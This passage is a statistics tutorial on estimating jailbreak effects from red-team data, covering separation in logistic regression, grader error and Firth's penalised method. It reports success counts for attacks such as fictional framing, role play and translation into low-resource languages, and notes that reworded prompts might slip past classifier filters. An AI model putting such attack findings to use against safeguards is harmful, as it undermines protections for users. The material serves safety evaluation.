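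A prior distribution doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a request has a 50% chance of being blocked, and that if it isn't, its failure rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After 100 safe responses, the probability that it is blocked is 99%. If the rates of unblocked requests instead follow a Beta distribution with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, so that 40% of them fail less than once in 10,000 tries, the same 100 responses give a probability of only 62.5%. The difference comes entirely from an assumption about failure rates too small for 100 tries to measure.

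Feng and colleagues' main model has no point mass, and it predicts well. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points over 12 combinations of attack, model and grader. In one combination, the true share was 75.2% and the prediction was 74.3%. This accuracy doesn't show that the remaining quarter would ever succeed, because over 1,000 attempts a Beta distribution with many tiny values looks much like a point mass.

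The problem is worse with only one 0/1 outcome per person or prompt. Moriña, Puig and Navarro (2021), in *Analysis of zero inflated dichotomous variables from a Bayesian perspective*, studied 1,564 workers, of whom 430 had gone to work while sick. Another 946 had never been sick, so their zeros were structural. The rate was 70% among the 618 who had been sick but 27% among all workers. Without the sickness records, an analyst sees only the 27%, which is the share at risk multiplied by the rate among those at risk, and any share and rate with that product fit the data equally well.

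Moriña and colleagues separate the share at risk from the rate by assuming that the share is below 0.5 and the rate is above 0.5. Their 95% intervals are 0.27 to 0.49 for the share and 0.55 to 0.99 for the rate. But given a product of 0.275, those assumptions already limit the share to between 0.275 and 0.5 and the rate to between 0.55 and 1, so the data determined little beyond the product.

### Different graders, different coefficients

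Nguyen and colleagues used three graders. A keyword filter counts a response as unsafe if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. A classifier fine-tuned on human preferences between pairs of responses gives each response a risk score. The third is the Qwen3 grader from the running example. The counts of unsafe outputs below are out of 150, from 50 requests to each of three models.

| Form of the request | Keyword filter | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3 grader |
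|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 19 | 2 | 12 |
| Fictional framing | 99 | 0 | 56 |
| Low-resource languages | 144 | 94 | 4 |

Translation into languages with little training data was the most successful of eight attacks according to the keyword filter and the least successful according to Qwen3. The graders differ in more than strictness, because the classifier counted far more successes than Qwen3 for the translations and far fewer for the fictional framing.

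The choice of grader can create separation by itself. On Vicuna, the framing coefficient is 0.40 with the Qwen3 grader and 2.11 with the keyword filter. With the classifier, it is minus infinity, because the classifier flagged two of the plain responses and none of the framed ones. Each request had only one response in each condition, so these differences can't come from how the graders choose among several responses.

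Nguyen and colleagues had no independent reference labels, so they couldn't establish which grader was right, and the graders may partly be measuring different things. But the keyword filter clearly overcounts on the translations. They read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The filter counts these responses because they contain no refusal phrase, even though they don't help anyone do harm.

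A keyword filter can make a feature predict the outcome by construction, because a prompt can change the words the filter looks for without changing whether the response is harmful. Suppose the feature is an instruction never to apologise, and every refusal phrase on the grader's list is an apology. If the model follows the instruction, the grader labels every response with the feature as unsafe, even polite refusals. If some responses without the feature do contain an apology, the data are separated. More trials won't help, because the infinite coefficient correctly describes the labels, though it isn't evidence about harm.

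Language-model graders can have a subtler version of the same problem. Under its instructions, the Qwen3 grader should ignore disclaimers when scoring, except in creative content, where they make a response less convincing. The running example's feature is a fictional framing, so this rule may apply differently to the table's two rows. If it does, the exception would lower the count of unsafe outputs for framed requests, so it can't explain why they produced 15 and the plain requests produced none.

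### How one false label makes the estimate finite

Grading errors can also hide separation. Suppose a model never complies with plain requests, but the grader wrongly marks 2% of safe responses as unsafe. The chance of at least one false label among 50 safe responses is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64%. The data then usually overlap, and the software prints an ordinary coefficient without warning.

The size of that coefficient depends on how many false labels happen to occur. If the 15 unsafe framed outputs in the Llama 2 data stay as they are, one false label among the plain requests (probability 37%) gives an odds ratio of 21, and two (probability 19%) give 10.3. A test for separation won't reveal the problem, because the recorded labels do overlap.

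A larger sample makes the wrong answer more precise. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

$$\text{measured rate} = s\,p + f\,(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the true rate of unsafe outputs, $s$ is the share of them that the grader catches and $f$ is its false-positive rate. Take $s = 1$, $f = 0.02$ and true rates of 0 for plain requests and 30% for framed ones. The measured rates approach 2% and 31.4%, and the odds ratio approaches 22, although the true one is infinite.

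In this example the error shrinks the effect. *Robust Neural Network Classification via Double Regularization* (2021) proves that, under mild conditions, ordinary logistic regression with one predictor always underestimates the coefficient if the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label. If the chance also depends on the feature, the error can go in either direction. A comparison between two models can therefore be unfair even if the grader is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the grader is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the grader makes different kinds of errors on the two models.

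### Checking for each cause

The quickest check is usually to read the responses that decide whether the data are separated. For Llama 2, these are the 50 responses to plain requests and the 15 responses to framed requests that the grader marked as unsafe. One clear case of harmful compliance among the 50 would end the separation. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that all graders score the same saved responses, and that evaluators compare the results with independent reference labels for several attacks, languages and response styles. Comparing totals isn't enough, because two graders can count the same number of unsafe outputs but disagree about which ones are unsafe.

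Graders often disagree at a higher rate than rare failures occur. Larsen's two language-model graders disagreed on about 11% of labels (they agreed on 89.1%), which is far too many if the true failure rate is 1%. We need 299 safe responses, all labelled correctly, to show with 95% confidence that a grader's false-positive rate is below 1%, and they should resemble the responses in the nearly empty row. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting grader accuracy separately for each model and attack method.

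Repeated sampling can reveal rare failures. Larsen recommends between one and ten responses per prompt, depending on the temperature, but only to recover the prompt's usual label. If a prompt fails 1% of the time, ten responses will miss the failure in about 90% of cases. For a limited budget, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes using the first few outcomes and the similarities between prompts to rank those that haven't failed yet, then rerunning the most suspicious ones. It also helps to check that the repeats differ, because a fixed random seed can make 100 calls return the same response.

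False labels accumulate in repeated sampling too, and stopping at the first response labelled unsafe causes further problems. If a grader scores 100 safe responses to each request, a false-positive rate of 0.7% would make half of the requests look unsafe. Nguyen and colleagues found that share for Llama 2. When they read the outputs, they judged that about 42% of the requests had at least one truly unsafe response, and they mostly agreed with Qwen3 about which ones. So most of these failures are probably real, though the review was informal and used no fixed criteria.

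Confirming a hard block requires inspecting the pipeline. The developer can check whether the filter's logs contain an entry for each try recorded as a zero, whether the refusals are word-for-word identical, and whether failures appear when the filter is off. The developer can also check the code to see whether the filter applies a fixed rule or a classifier with a threshold, since a reworded prompt might get past a classifier. Outside evaluators often can't see any of this. They can report the number of tries and an upper limit on the failure rate, which is about 3% with 95% confidence after 100 tries without a failure.

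### Regressions that model label error

If regrading has produced estimates of $s$ and $f$, an analyst can build them into the regression. The probability of a recorded unsafe label becomes $f + (s-f)\,\sigma(x^\top\beta)$, and maximum likelihood estimates $\beta$ as before. This corrects the odds ratio but may reintroduce separation. In the Llama 2 example with one false label, the recorded rate for plain requests is 2%. With $f = 0.02$, false positives account for that entire rate, so the estimated true rate is zero and the coefficient is infinite again.

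Other methods estimate the error rates together with the coefficients, or do without them. *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities* (2016) describes a model by Copas in which every label has the same chance of being wrong, versions in which errors go in only one direction, and a robust alternative that needs no error rates. The Copas model gives less weight to trials with extreme fitted log-odds. This is risky in red-teaming, because a single unsafe output among hundreds of refusals could be a labelling mistake or the failure the evaluators were looking for.

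*COMBO and COMMA* (2025) describes the R package COMBO, which lets the grader's error rates depend on prompt features. This suits a grader that makes more errors on fiction or translations. But the model's likelihood has more than one peak, because swapping the meanings of "safe" and "unsafe" and adjusting the other parameters gives the same fit. The analyst has to choose between the peaks using outside knowledge, such as that the grader is right more often than not.

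A regression can't distinguish a filter from a grader that misses failures. Tomo, Eguchi and Yoneoka (2026), in *Zero-Inflated Logistic Regression Models with Shared Design*, point out that both lead to the same equation:

$$P(\text{recorded unsafe}) = \sigma(x^\top\gamma)\,\sigma(x^\top\beta).$$

One factor is the probability of an unsafe output when nothing blocks the prompt. The other is either the probability that the prompt gets past the filter or the probability that the grader detects the harm.

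Ignoring the extra factor can reverse the sign of a coefficient. Suppose a filter stops 90% of role-play prompts and 10% of others. Of the prompts that get through, the model complies with 40% of those with role play and 20% of the rest. Among these prompts, role play multiplies the odds of compliance by 2.7. Across all prompts, including those the filter stops, the compliance rates are 4% with role play and 18% without it, an odds ratio of 0.19. Both odds ratios are correct, but 0.19 describes the whole system and 2.7 describes the model if the filter fails.

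The two-factor model has serious limits for red-team data. Swapping $\beta$ and $\gamma$ leaves the likelihood unchanged, so we can't tell from the data which set of coefficients belongs to the filter and which to the model. Tomo and colleagues prove that, apart from this swap, the coefficients are unique in a large enough population, but only if at least one feature is continuous. A single on-off feature gives two observed rates for four parameters, so many sets of coefficients fit perfectly.

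The two-factor model doesn't fix separation either. Tomo and colleagues show that it has no finite maximum likelihood estimate if separating weights exist for both factors. When both factors use the same features, weights that separate the data for one also separate them for the other, so the Llama 2 table still has no finite estimate. A log of the filter's decisions is more useful than this model because it lets the analyst leave out the blocked trials and fit an ordinary regression to the rest, as Moriña and colleagues did with the workers who had been sick.

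## How does Firth's penalty produce a finite estimate?

Firth developed his method in 1993 to reduce bias in maximum likelihood estimates, which are slightly wrong on average. He changed the equations behind them so that most of this error disappears. The changed equations also have a finite solution when the data are separated. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) uses them for that reason, because a model could choose the safe option in every run.

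### The bias Firth wanted to remove

In small samples, maximum likelihood estimates of logistic regression coefficients tend to be too far from zero. Rainey and McCaskey (2021) call this bias substantial in *Estimating logit models with small samples*. It arises because log-odds are a curved function of the probability. Suppose a model's true rate of unsafe outputs is 10%, which is a log-odds of −2.20, and an evaluator runs 100 trials. Counts of 5 and 15 unsafe outputs are about equally likely. They give estimates of −2.94 and −1.73, which average −2.34, further from zero than the true value.

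For a single group of $n$ trials with true rate $p$, the largest part of this bias is

$$b = \frac{2p-1}{2np(1-p)},$$

or −0.044 in the example. Statisticians call it the first-order bias, and it halves when $n$ doubles. The formula is an approximation that leaves out the possibility of an infinite estimate. Strictly speaking, the estimate has no finite average even here, because about one dataset in 38,000 would contain no unsafe outputs at all.

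Firth's method changes the equations that define the estimate before they are solved, so it never needs the maximum likelihood estimate. Sun, Sinha and colleagues (2010), in *Bias reduction in conditional logistic regression*, call it "bias preventive" for this reason. Fitting the model first and then subtracting the bias calculated at the maximum likelihood estimate is impossible when that estimate is infinite.

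### Changing the equations

At the peak of the log-likelihood, its slope is zero for every coefficient. Statisticians call this slope the score function, which is unrelated to the scores that separate trials. Write $y_i$ for the outcome of trial $i$, $p_i$ for its fitted probability and $x_{ir}$ for its value of feature $r$. In logistic regression, the maximum likelihood equations are

$$\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,x_{ir} = 0.$$

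For the Llama 2 data, maximum likelihood requires the fitted number of unsafe outputs to equal the observed number in each group. None of the 50 plain requests produced an unsafe output, so their fitted probability $p_0$ must satisfy $50p_0 = 0$, which is impossible with finite log-odds.

Potts, Deutscher and Bergherr (2026), in *Adressing Separation*, who extend Firth's method to models of when an event happens, set out the general derivation.

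1. Approximate the slope near the true coefficients by a second-order Taylor expansion. Taking averages gives a formula for the first-order bias $b$.
2. Near the truth, adding a small amount $c$ to the slope moves the estimate by $I^{-1}c$. Here $I$ is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply the data are expected to determine the coefficients.
3. Choose $c$ so that this movement cancels the bias, which gives $c = -Ib$.

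With a single group, the information is $np(1-p)$, so $c = \tfrac12 - p$. The equation becomes $y - np + \tfrac12 - p = 0$, where $y$ is the number of unsafe outputs. Its solution is $p = (y + \tfrac12)/(n+1)$, which is never 0 or 1.

With several features, the information matrix is $I = \sum_i w_i x_i x_i^\top$, where $w_i = p_i(1-p_i)$. The correction for coefficient $r$ is half the trace of $I^{-1}\,\partial I/\partial\beta_r$. Since the derivative of $w_i$ with respect to $\beta_r$ is $w_i(1-2p_i)x_{ir}$, the correction works out as

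$$c_r = \sum_i h_i\left(\tfrac12 - p_i\right)x_{ir}, \qquad h_i = w_i\,x_i^\top I^{-1}x_i.$$

Adding it to the maximum likelihood equations gives Firth's equations for logistic regression:

$$\sum_i \left\{y_i - p_i + h_i\left(\tfrac12 - p_i\right)\right\}x_{ir} = 0.$$

The remaining bias shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n^2$ instead of $1/n$, as R-universe's *Bias reduction using Firth's penalized likelihood technique* notes.

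### Fractions of a trial

Here $h_i$ is the leverage of trial $i$, which measures how strongly the fit at that trial depends on the trial's own outcome. It lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all trials add up to the number of coefficients, including the intercept.

The correction $h_i(\tfrac12 - p_i)$ equals the contribution of two extra trials with the same features as trial $i$, each weighted $h_i/2$, one ending in an unsafe output and the other in a safe one. Geroldinger, Blagus and colleagues (2022), in *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence*, use this equivalence to describe Firth's method as maximum likelihood on an enlarged dataset. The total weight of these pseudo-trials equals the number of coefficients, regardless of the number of real trials. Each regression in *Please Reach Out* has 45 coefficients and 840 responses, so the pseudo-trials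 have about one-nineteenth of the weight of the real ones.

The running example has two coefficients, so the penalty adds two pseudo-trials. The fit for each group depends only on that group, so each of its 50 trials has a leverage of 1/50. Each group gains half an unsafe output and half a safe one, as Šinkovec and colleagues note for any table with two rows and two columns.

| Llama 2-7B | Unsafe outputs | Safe outputs | Fitted rate |
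|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.5 | 50.5 | 0.5/51 = 0.98% |
| Fictional framing | 15.5 | 35.5 | 15.5/51 = 30.4% |

The framing coefficient is the log of (50.5 × 15.5)/(0.5 × 35.5), or 3.79, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 44.1. The intercept is −4.62.

Firth's penalty can also give different estimates for results that all have an infinite maximum likelihood estimate. Nguyen and colleagues found counts of 1, 15 and 25 unsafe outputs, each against 0 in 50 plain requests, and Firth's odds ratios for these comparisons are 3.1, 44 and 101.

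The same half-counts are useful when analysts need the logarithm of a rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses logarithmic scales to relate unsafe rates on challenging prompts to those in deployment. In the extremism category, all three earlier models had zero unsafe outputs, and the study smooths the rates with the Jeffreys prior, the prior behind Firth's penalty.

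Adding 0.5 to every cell is equivalent to Firth's method only when each group has its own coefficient. The invented example with role play and a warning in the system prompt has four groups of ten trials but only three coefficients. The pseudo-trials therefore have a total weight of 3, which is divided unequally among the groups.

| Role play | Warning | Unsafe outputs in 10 trials | Weight of pseudo-trials | Firth's fitted rate |
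|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2 | 0.96 | 22.9% |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.23 | 0.9% |
| Yes | No | 10 | 0.83 | 95.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 0.97 | 41.1% |

The group with no unsafe outputs gains only 0.12 of an unsafe output, because the other three groups largely determine its fitted rate. The role-play coefficient is 4.37 and the warning coefficient is −3.51, whereas under maximum likelihood they were plus infinity and minus infinity, respectively.

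### Why the estimate is always finite

Firth's equations also describe the peak of a function, the penalised log-likelihood:

$$\ell^*(\beta) = \ell(\beta) + \tfrac12\log\left|X^\top W(\beta)X\right|.$$

$X$ is the table of features with one row per trial, and $W$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights $p_i(1-p_i)$. $X^\top WX$ is the Fisher information, and the vertical bars denote its determinant, which is zero if the data contain no information about some weighted sum of the coefficients. In Bayesian terms, the square root of this determinant is the Jeffreys prior, and Firth's estimate is the most probable set of coefficients given the data and that prior.

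For the Llama 2 data, the penalty is $\tfrac12\log[50p_0(1-p_0)] + \tfrac12\log[50p_1(1-p_1)]$. The table below shows its effect as the framing coefficient grows and the fitted rate for framed requests stays at 30%.

| Framing coefficient | Log-likelihood | Penalty term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −33.362 | 1.652 | −31.710 |
| 3.79 | −31.025 | 0.803 | −30.222 |
| 6 | −30.596 | −0.293 | −30.889 |
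| 8 | −30.550 | −1.292 | −31.842 |
| 10 | −30.544 | −2.292 | −32.836 |

The log-likelihood cannot exceed −30.543, but the penalty term falls without limit, by about 0.5 for each unit added to a large coefficient. Their sum therefore reaches its maximum at a finite value of the coefficient.

Kosmidis and Firth prove that the penalised estimate is finite in every logistic regression in which $X$ has full rank, meaning that no feature is an exact weighted sum of the others and the intercept. If some coefficients grow without limit, the fitted log-odds of some trials also grow without limit in one direction or the other, so their probabilities approach 0 or 1 and their weights $p_i(1-p_i)$ approach zero. In the other trials, the changes in the coefficients cancel out, so the log-odds stay finite and these trials contain no information about the changes. The determinant of the Fisher information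 matrix therefore approaches zero, and its logarithm approaches minus infinity. The log-likelihood is never above zero, so the penalised log-likelihood also approaches minus infinity, and any finite set of coefficients gives a higher value.

The proof doesn't depend on the outcomes, so it covers complete separation, quasi-complete separation and even a dataset with no unsafe outputs. It does require the design matrix to have full rank. If every role-play prompt in a dataset is also in French and every other prompt is in English, the columns for role play and language are identical, and Firth's method can't divide the effect between them.

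Recoding the features doesn't change the fit either. Under maximum likelihood, the choice of baseline determined which coefficients were infinite. With Firth's method, coding the framed requests as 0 and the plain ones as 1 changes the coefficient from 3.79 to −3.79 but leaves the fitted rates the same. Geroldinger and colleagues point out that other proposals for penalised logistic regression lack this property.

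A finite estimate can still depend heavily on the weight given to the penalty. Kosmidis and Firth show that the estimates remain finite if any positive number $a$ replaces the ½ in front of the log-determinant. In the running example, this adds $a$ to each cell instead of ½. The odds ratio is 216 for $a = 0.1$, 44.1 for $a = 0.5$ and 22.7 for $a = 1$. Using ½ removes the first-order bias, but separation alone is no reason to prefer it.

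### Shrinkage towards one half

Kosmidis and Firth also prove that the determinant is largest when all the coefficients are zero, which makes every fitted probability ½, and that its logarithm is a concave function of the probabilities. Firth's fitted probabilities are therefore closer to ½ than those of maximum likelihood, by a measure of distance that depends on the information matrix. With plenty of data the difference is small. On Vicuna, where both groups produced unsafe outputs, Firth's method changes the framing coefficient only from 0.40 to 0.39.

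Firth's method moves the probabilities as a whole towards ½, but it can move an individual coefficient away from zero. Suppose a feature has 1 unsafe output in 10 trials and the baseline has 50 in 500. Both rates are 10%, so the maximum likelihood coefficient is zero. Firth's method in effect adds half an unsafe output and half a safe output to each group, which gives rates of 1.5/11 (13.6%) and 50.5/501 (10.1%) and an odds ratio of 1.41. The smaller group's rate changes more because the same addition is a larger share of its data.

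This can be seriously misleading when failures are rare. If neither group has any unsafe outputs, the fitted rates are 0.5/11 and 0.5/501, and the odds ratio is 47.7. An analyst who ranks features by Firth's coefficient alone could put a feature that never produced an unsafe output at the top of the list only because red-teamers seldom tried it. A confidence interval would show how poorly the data determine that coefficient. Printing the counts next to the coefficients would also help by making the cause obvious.

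### Fitting the model

Software can maximise the penalised log-likelihood directly. Kosmidis and Firth also describe a simpler method that repeatedly runs an ordinary logistic regression program. For the standard version of Firth's method, it works as follows.

1. Find a finite starting point, for instance by adding 0.01 to each trial's unsafe count and 0.02 to its total, then fitting by maximum likelihood.
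2. Calculate every trial's fitted probability and leverage from the current coefficients.
3. Return to the original data, and add $h_i/2$ to the unsafe count of trial $i$ and $h_i$ to its total.
4. Fit an ordinary logistic regression to the altered data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the coefficients stop changing.

The repetition is necessary because the leverages and the coefficients depend on each other. For the two-group Llama 2 table, the leverages are 1/50 whatever the coefficients, so a single refit is enough. In the example with role play and a warning, if every group starts with a pseudo-trial weight of 0.75, the weight for the group with no unsafe outputs falls to 0.28, then 0.24, then 0.235, and barely changes after that.

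Replacing $y_i$ with $y_i + h_i(\tfrac12 - p_i)$ instead, and leaving the totals alone, solves the same equations. But an unsafe output with a fitted probability below ½ would then count as more than one unsafe output in one trial, and standard software may report an error or become unstable. Changing both $y_i$ and the total avoids this.

Full refits aren't necessary either. In *Bias reduction, the Jeffreys prior and GLIM* (1992), Firth showed that the usual fitting algorithm, iterative weighted least squares, finds the estimate if the program adjusts its working values at each cycle by a simple function of the leverages. Kosmidis and Firth extend the idea to other models in *A generic algorithm for reducing bias in parametric estimation* and interpret the steps as a series of bias corrections.

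The computation is fast enough for most red-team tables. Kosmidis and Firth fitted 200 coefficients to 1,000 simulated outcomes in 2.7 seconds on a laptop. The R packages logistf and brglm2 implement the method.

### What simulations have found

Nine years after Firth's paper, Heinze and Schemper proposed the method as "an ideal solution to separation" and applied it to two cancer studies. Kosmidis and Firth summarise extensive simulations in which Firth's estimates were finite even when the data were separated. The estimates were usually closer to zero than the maximum likelihood estimates when both were finite. Heinze and Schemper conjectured that Firth's estimates are always finite, and Kosmidis and Firth later proved it.

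Van Smeden and colleagues measured the bias in a larger comparison, simulating 10,000 datasets for each of 465 scenarios. In one part, they used one to four normally distributed features, with true odds ratios from ¼ to 4, and equal numbers of events and non-events.

| Events per feature | Average relative bias, maximum likelihood | Average relative bias, Firth | Mean squared error, maximum likelihood | Mean squared error, Firth |
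|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 30 | 7.8% | 0.1% | 0.160 | 0.118 |
| 35 to 50 | 3.6% | 0.1% | 0.063 | 0.055 |
| 55 to 150 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.025 | 0.024 |

Firth's method does better in every row. It removes nearly all the bias and also has lower mean squared error, so the estimates don't become more variable. But van Smeden and colleagues chose these scenarios so that separation would almost never occur. The results are therefore strong evidence about Firth's original aim of reducing bias, but only weak evidence about separated data like the Llama 2 table.

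Another of their separation scenarios had datasets of only eight observations, with four events and a true coefficient of 1.39. Firth's average error was 0.012. Maximum likelihood's was 0.57 after they removed the datasets identified as separated, and 1.67 if they removed only the fits that failed to converge under R's default settings. Although Firth's estimates were almost exactly right on average, their mean squared error was 1.08, so the estimate from a single dataset typically missed the true value by about 1.0.

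Šinkovec and colleagues tested conditions closer to red-teaming. Their 72 scenarios combined 80, 200 or 500 observations with 2, 5 or 10 features, an outcome rate of 10% or 25%, and a true coefficient of 0, 0.35, 1.39 or 2.77 for the feature of interest. They simulated 1,000 datasets for each scenario. Firth's method was almost unbiased in many scenarios, but with 80 observations and strong effects it was biased towards zero, sometimes severely. This bias was larger when the outcome rate was 10%. Red-teamers look for strong effects on rare outcomes, so this result is more relevant to them than the near-zero biases in the table above.

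### Why 44 may be far from the truth

"Bias-reduced" describes the average of the estimates over many hypothetical datasets from the same experiment. An evaluator has only one dataset. If it is separated, it is usually either extreme compared with the others or too small for the average estimate to be accurate.

Suppose the true rate is 30% for framed requests and one of three values for plain requests. For each value, we can average Firth's estimate of the framing coefficient over every possible result with 50 trials per group.

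| True rate, plain requests | True odds ratio | True coefficient | Average Firth coefficient | Chance of 0 unsafe outputs in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.1 | 2.10 | 2.09 | 7.7% |
| 1% | 42 | 3.75 | 3.27 | 60.5% |
| 0.1% | 428 | 6.06 | 3.71 | 95.1% |

If the true rate of unsafe outputs for plain requests is 5%, Firth's method is almost unbiased. But in a dataset where plain requests produce no unsafe outputs and framed ones produce 15, its odds ratio is 44, more than five times the true value. Lower estimates in other datasets offset this error on average, but an evaluator who has only this dataset still gets an estimate that is far too high. If the true rate is 0.1%, the same counts still give 44, which is now about a tenth of the true value. The method is also badly biased at this rate, because 50 trials would produce only 0.05 unsafe outputs on average, too few for a correction based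 on large samples to work.

The estimated odds ratio of 44 depends heavily on how many plain requests the evaluators sent. When a group of $n$ trials has no unsafe outputs, its fitted odds are $0.5/(n+0.5)$, or $1/(2n+1)$. The running example has 50 plain requests, so the odds ratio is 101 times the framed group's fitted odds of 0.437. If there had been 25 plain requests, again with no unsafe outputs, the estimate would have been 22, and with 100 it would have been 88.

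Šinkovec and colleagues reanalysed two real studies, one of bowel purgatives and one of parasites in birds, that show how much these estimates can change. One purgative had always worked, and after its first failure its Firth coefficient fell from 1.95 to 1.01 and its odds ratio from 7.0 to 2.7. In the bird study, the coefficient for omnivores compared with seed-eaters fell from 2.17 to 1.24 with more birds. The later estimates aren't necessarily the true values, especially for the birds, because the researchers collected more data to remove the separation.

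There is some outside evidence for Llama 2. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the plain requests, half of the requests produced at least one output graded unsafe. That means at least 25 of the 5,000 responses, or 0.5%, were graded unsafe. If the true rate for framed requests is 30%, a plain rate of at least 0.5% means an odds ratio of at most about 85. A plain rate above 5.8% would produce 50 safe responses in a row less than 5% of the time, and 5.8% corresponds to an odds ratio of about 7. An estimate of 44 lies between these limits, but so do many other values.

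The bias reduction also applies only to the log odds ratio. Kenne Pagui, Salvan and Sartori explain in *Median bias reduction of maximum likelihood estimates* (2016) that bias correction depends on the scale used for the model's parameters. Exponentiating an unbiased estimate of the log odds ratio doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the odds ratio. In the first row of the table, the average coefficient estimate is almost exactly the true value, but the average odds ratio estimate is about 11 and the true value is 8.1. Fitted probabilities are biased too, because the penalty moves them towards ½ and so overstates the probability of rare failures.

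All these averages also assume that the evaluators fixed the prompts and the number of trials in advance, which is not the case when an attacker responds to earlier results.

### Other link functions

The logit is one of several links between a weighted sum of features and a probability. Probit regression uses the normal distribution instead, and the complementary log-log link uses an asymmetric curve. Kosmidis and Firth prove that the Jeffreys penalty still gives finite estimates for both, and for any other link whose weights approach zero as the weighted sum goes to plus or minus infinity. The log link doesn't meet this condition because its weights, $p/(1-p)$, grow without limit as the fitted probability approaches 1.

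The direction of the shrinkage can change with the link function. Probit estimates still move towards ½, but under the complementary log-log link the determinant is largest when every probability is about 0.80. Under its mirror image, the log-log link, the determinant is largest when every probability is about 0.20. The choice of link makes little difference for the plain Llama 2 requests, because the 50 safe outputs outweigh the penalty. The fitted unsafe rate is 0.98% with the logit, 0.76% with the probit and 0.99% with the complementary log-log link.

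With these other links, the Jeffreys penalty also does not remove the first-order bias. Firth's general method still does, but with a different correction to the equations, so the penalised and bias-reduced estimates differ. An analyst using probit regression therefore has to check which estimate the software computes. The brglm2 package provides both.

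## Which intervals and tests belong with the penalised estimate?

Firth's odds ratio of 44 for the Llama 2 data could be far from the true value, so it needs an interval. A procedure for 95% confidence intervals should produce intervals that contain the true value in 95% of repetitions of the experiment, and the percentage that do is its coverage. Software offers two main kinds of interval for a Firth coefficient, and they differ widely on separated data. In the running example, the Wald interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.5 to 780, and the penalised profile interval runs from 5.6 to 5,700. Both assume that the 100 trials are independent, although each request appears twice.

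### The Wald interval

The Wald interval extends the same distance on both sides of the estimated coefficient.

1. Calculate the Fisher information at Firth's estimate. Each group contributes $np(1-p)$, which is 0.485 for the plain requests and 10.58 for the framed ones.
2. Add the inverses to get the variance of the framing coefficient: 2.06 + 0.09 = 2.15. Its square root, 1.47, is the standard error.
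3. Go 1.96 standard errors down and up from the estimate of 3.79, which gives 0.91 and 6.66.
4. Exponentiate both ends to get odds ratios of 2.5 and 780.

The matching test divides 3.79 by 1.47. The ratio is 2.58, and the p-value is 0.01.

On separated data, the maximum likelihood standard error grows without limit, which makes the Wald test useless. Kosmidis and Firth point out that Firth's standard errors are always finite, which avoids this problem.

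Nearly all of the variance in the running example comes from the plain requests, and its size depends on the half an unsafe output that the penalty added to them. The Wald interval applies this uncertainty equally in both directions, but small odds ratios fit the data much worse than large ones, so the interval's lower end is too low.

The exact limits also depend on the software. Since version 1.24.1, the R package logistf has calculated the variance from the data with the pseudo-trials included, according to its manual, *Firth's Bias-Reduced Logistic Regression* (Heinze, Ploner and colleagues, 2025). This makes the interval 2.6 to 760.

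### The penalised likelihood-ratio test

A likelihood-ratio test compares the best fit overall with the best fit when the coefficient is fixed at a hypothesised value, here zero.

1. Maximise the penalised log-likelihood over both coefficients. The maximum is −30.220.
2. Fix the framing coefficient at zero and maximise the same function over the intercept. Both groups then have a fitted rate of 16/102, or 15.7%, and the maximum is −40.400.
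3. Double the difference, which gives 20.4.
4. Compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The p-value is about 0.000006.

The squared Wald ratio has the same reference distribution but is only 6.7. The two tests would agree closely in a large sample without separation.

Step 2 has to keep the penalty of the two-coefficient model. The correct statistic is then 20.4, whether the framing is coded as 0 and 1 or as −1 and +1. If an analyst instead drops the framing from the model, runs Firth's method again and compares the two printed values, the result is 21.5 with the first coding and 22.9 with the second. The difference is small in this example, but a test shouldn't depend on the coding. By default, the comparison function in logistf uses the same penalty for both models when one is a special case of the other.

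### The penalised profile interval

The same test applies to any hypothesised value of the coefficient, not just zero. The 95% penalised profile interval contains every value that the test doesn't reject at the 5% level, which are those with a statistic of at most 3.84. "Profile" refers to maximising the penalised likelihood over the other coefficients again at each value.

| Framing coefficient | Odds ratio | Penalised likelihood-ratio statistic |
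|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20.4 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| 1.72 | 5.6 | 3.84 |
| 3.79 | 44 | 0 |
| 6 | 403 | 1.3 |
| 8.65 | 5,700 | 3.84 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 5.2 |

Software finds the two limits by search. The algorithm in logistf approximates the penalised log-likelihood by a quadratic curve, moves to where that curve crosses the threshold, and repeats until the limit stops changing. Each limit needs its own search, so a model with 45 coefficients needs 90 searches. The package therefore also offers Wald intervals, which require no search. Heinze and colleagues recommend plotting the profile first. A Wald interval is adequate if the profile is symmetric; otherwise the analyst should use the profile interval.

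The profile here is far from symmetric. The lower limit is 2.1 below the estimate on the log-odds scale, and the upper limit is 4.9 above it.

### Where the upper limit comes from

The two ends of the interval are so different because the data rule out small framing coefficients, while only the penalty limits large ones. If the coefficient were small, the fitted rates for the two groups would be close together, and 15 unsafe outputs against 0 would be very improbable. Making an already large coefficient larger doesn't worsen the fit, but the penalty adds about 1 to the test statistic for each additional unit.

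We can check this by changing the weight $a$ on the log-determinant, which is ½ in Firth's method.

| Weight $a$ | Estimated odds ratio | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary likelihood) | infinite | 10 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 216 | 8.2 | 130 billion |
| 0.5 (Firth) | 44 | 5.6 | 5,700 |
| 1 | 22.7 | 4.3 | 420 |

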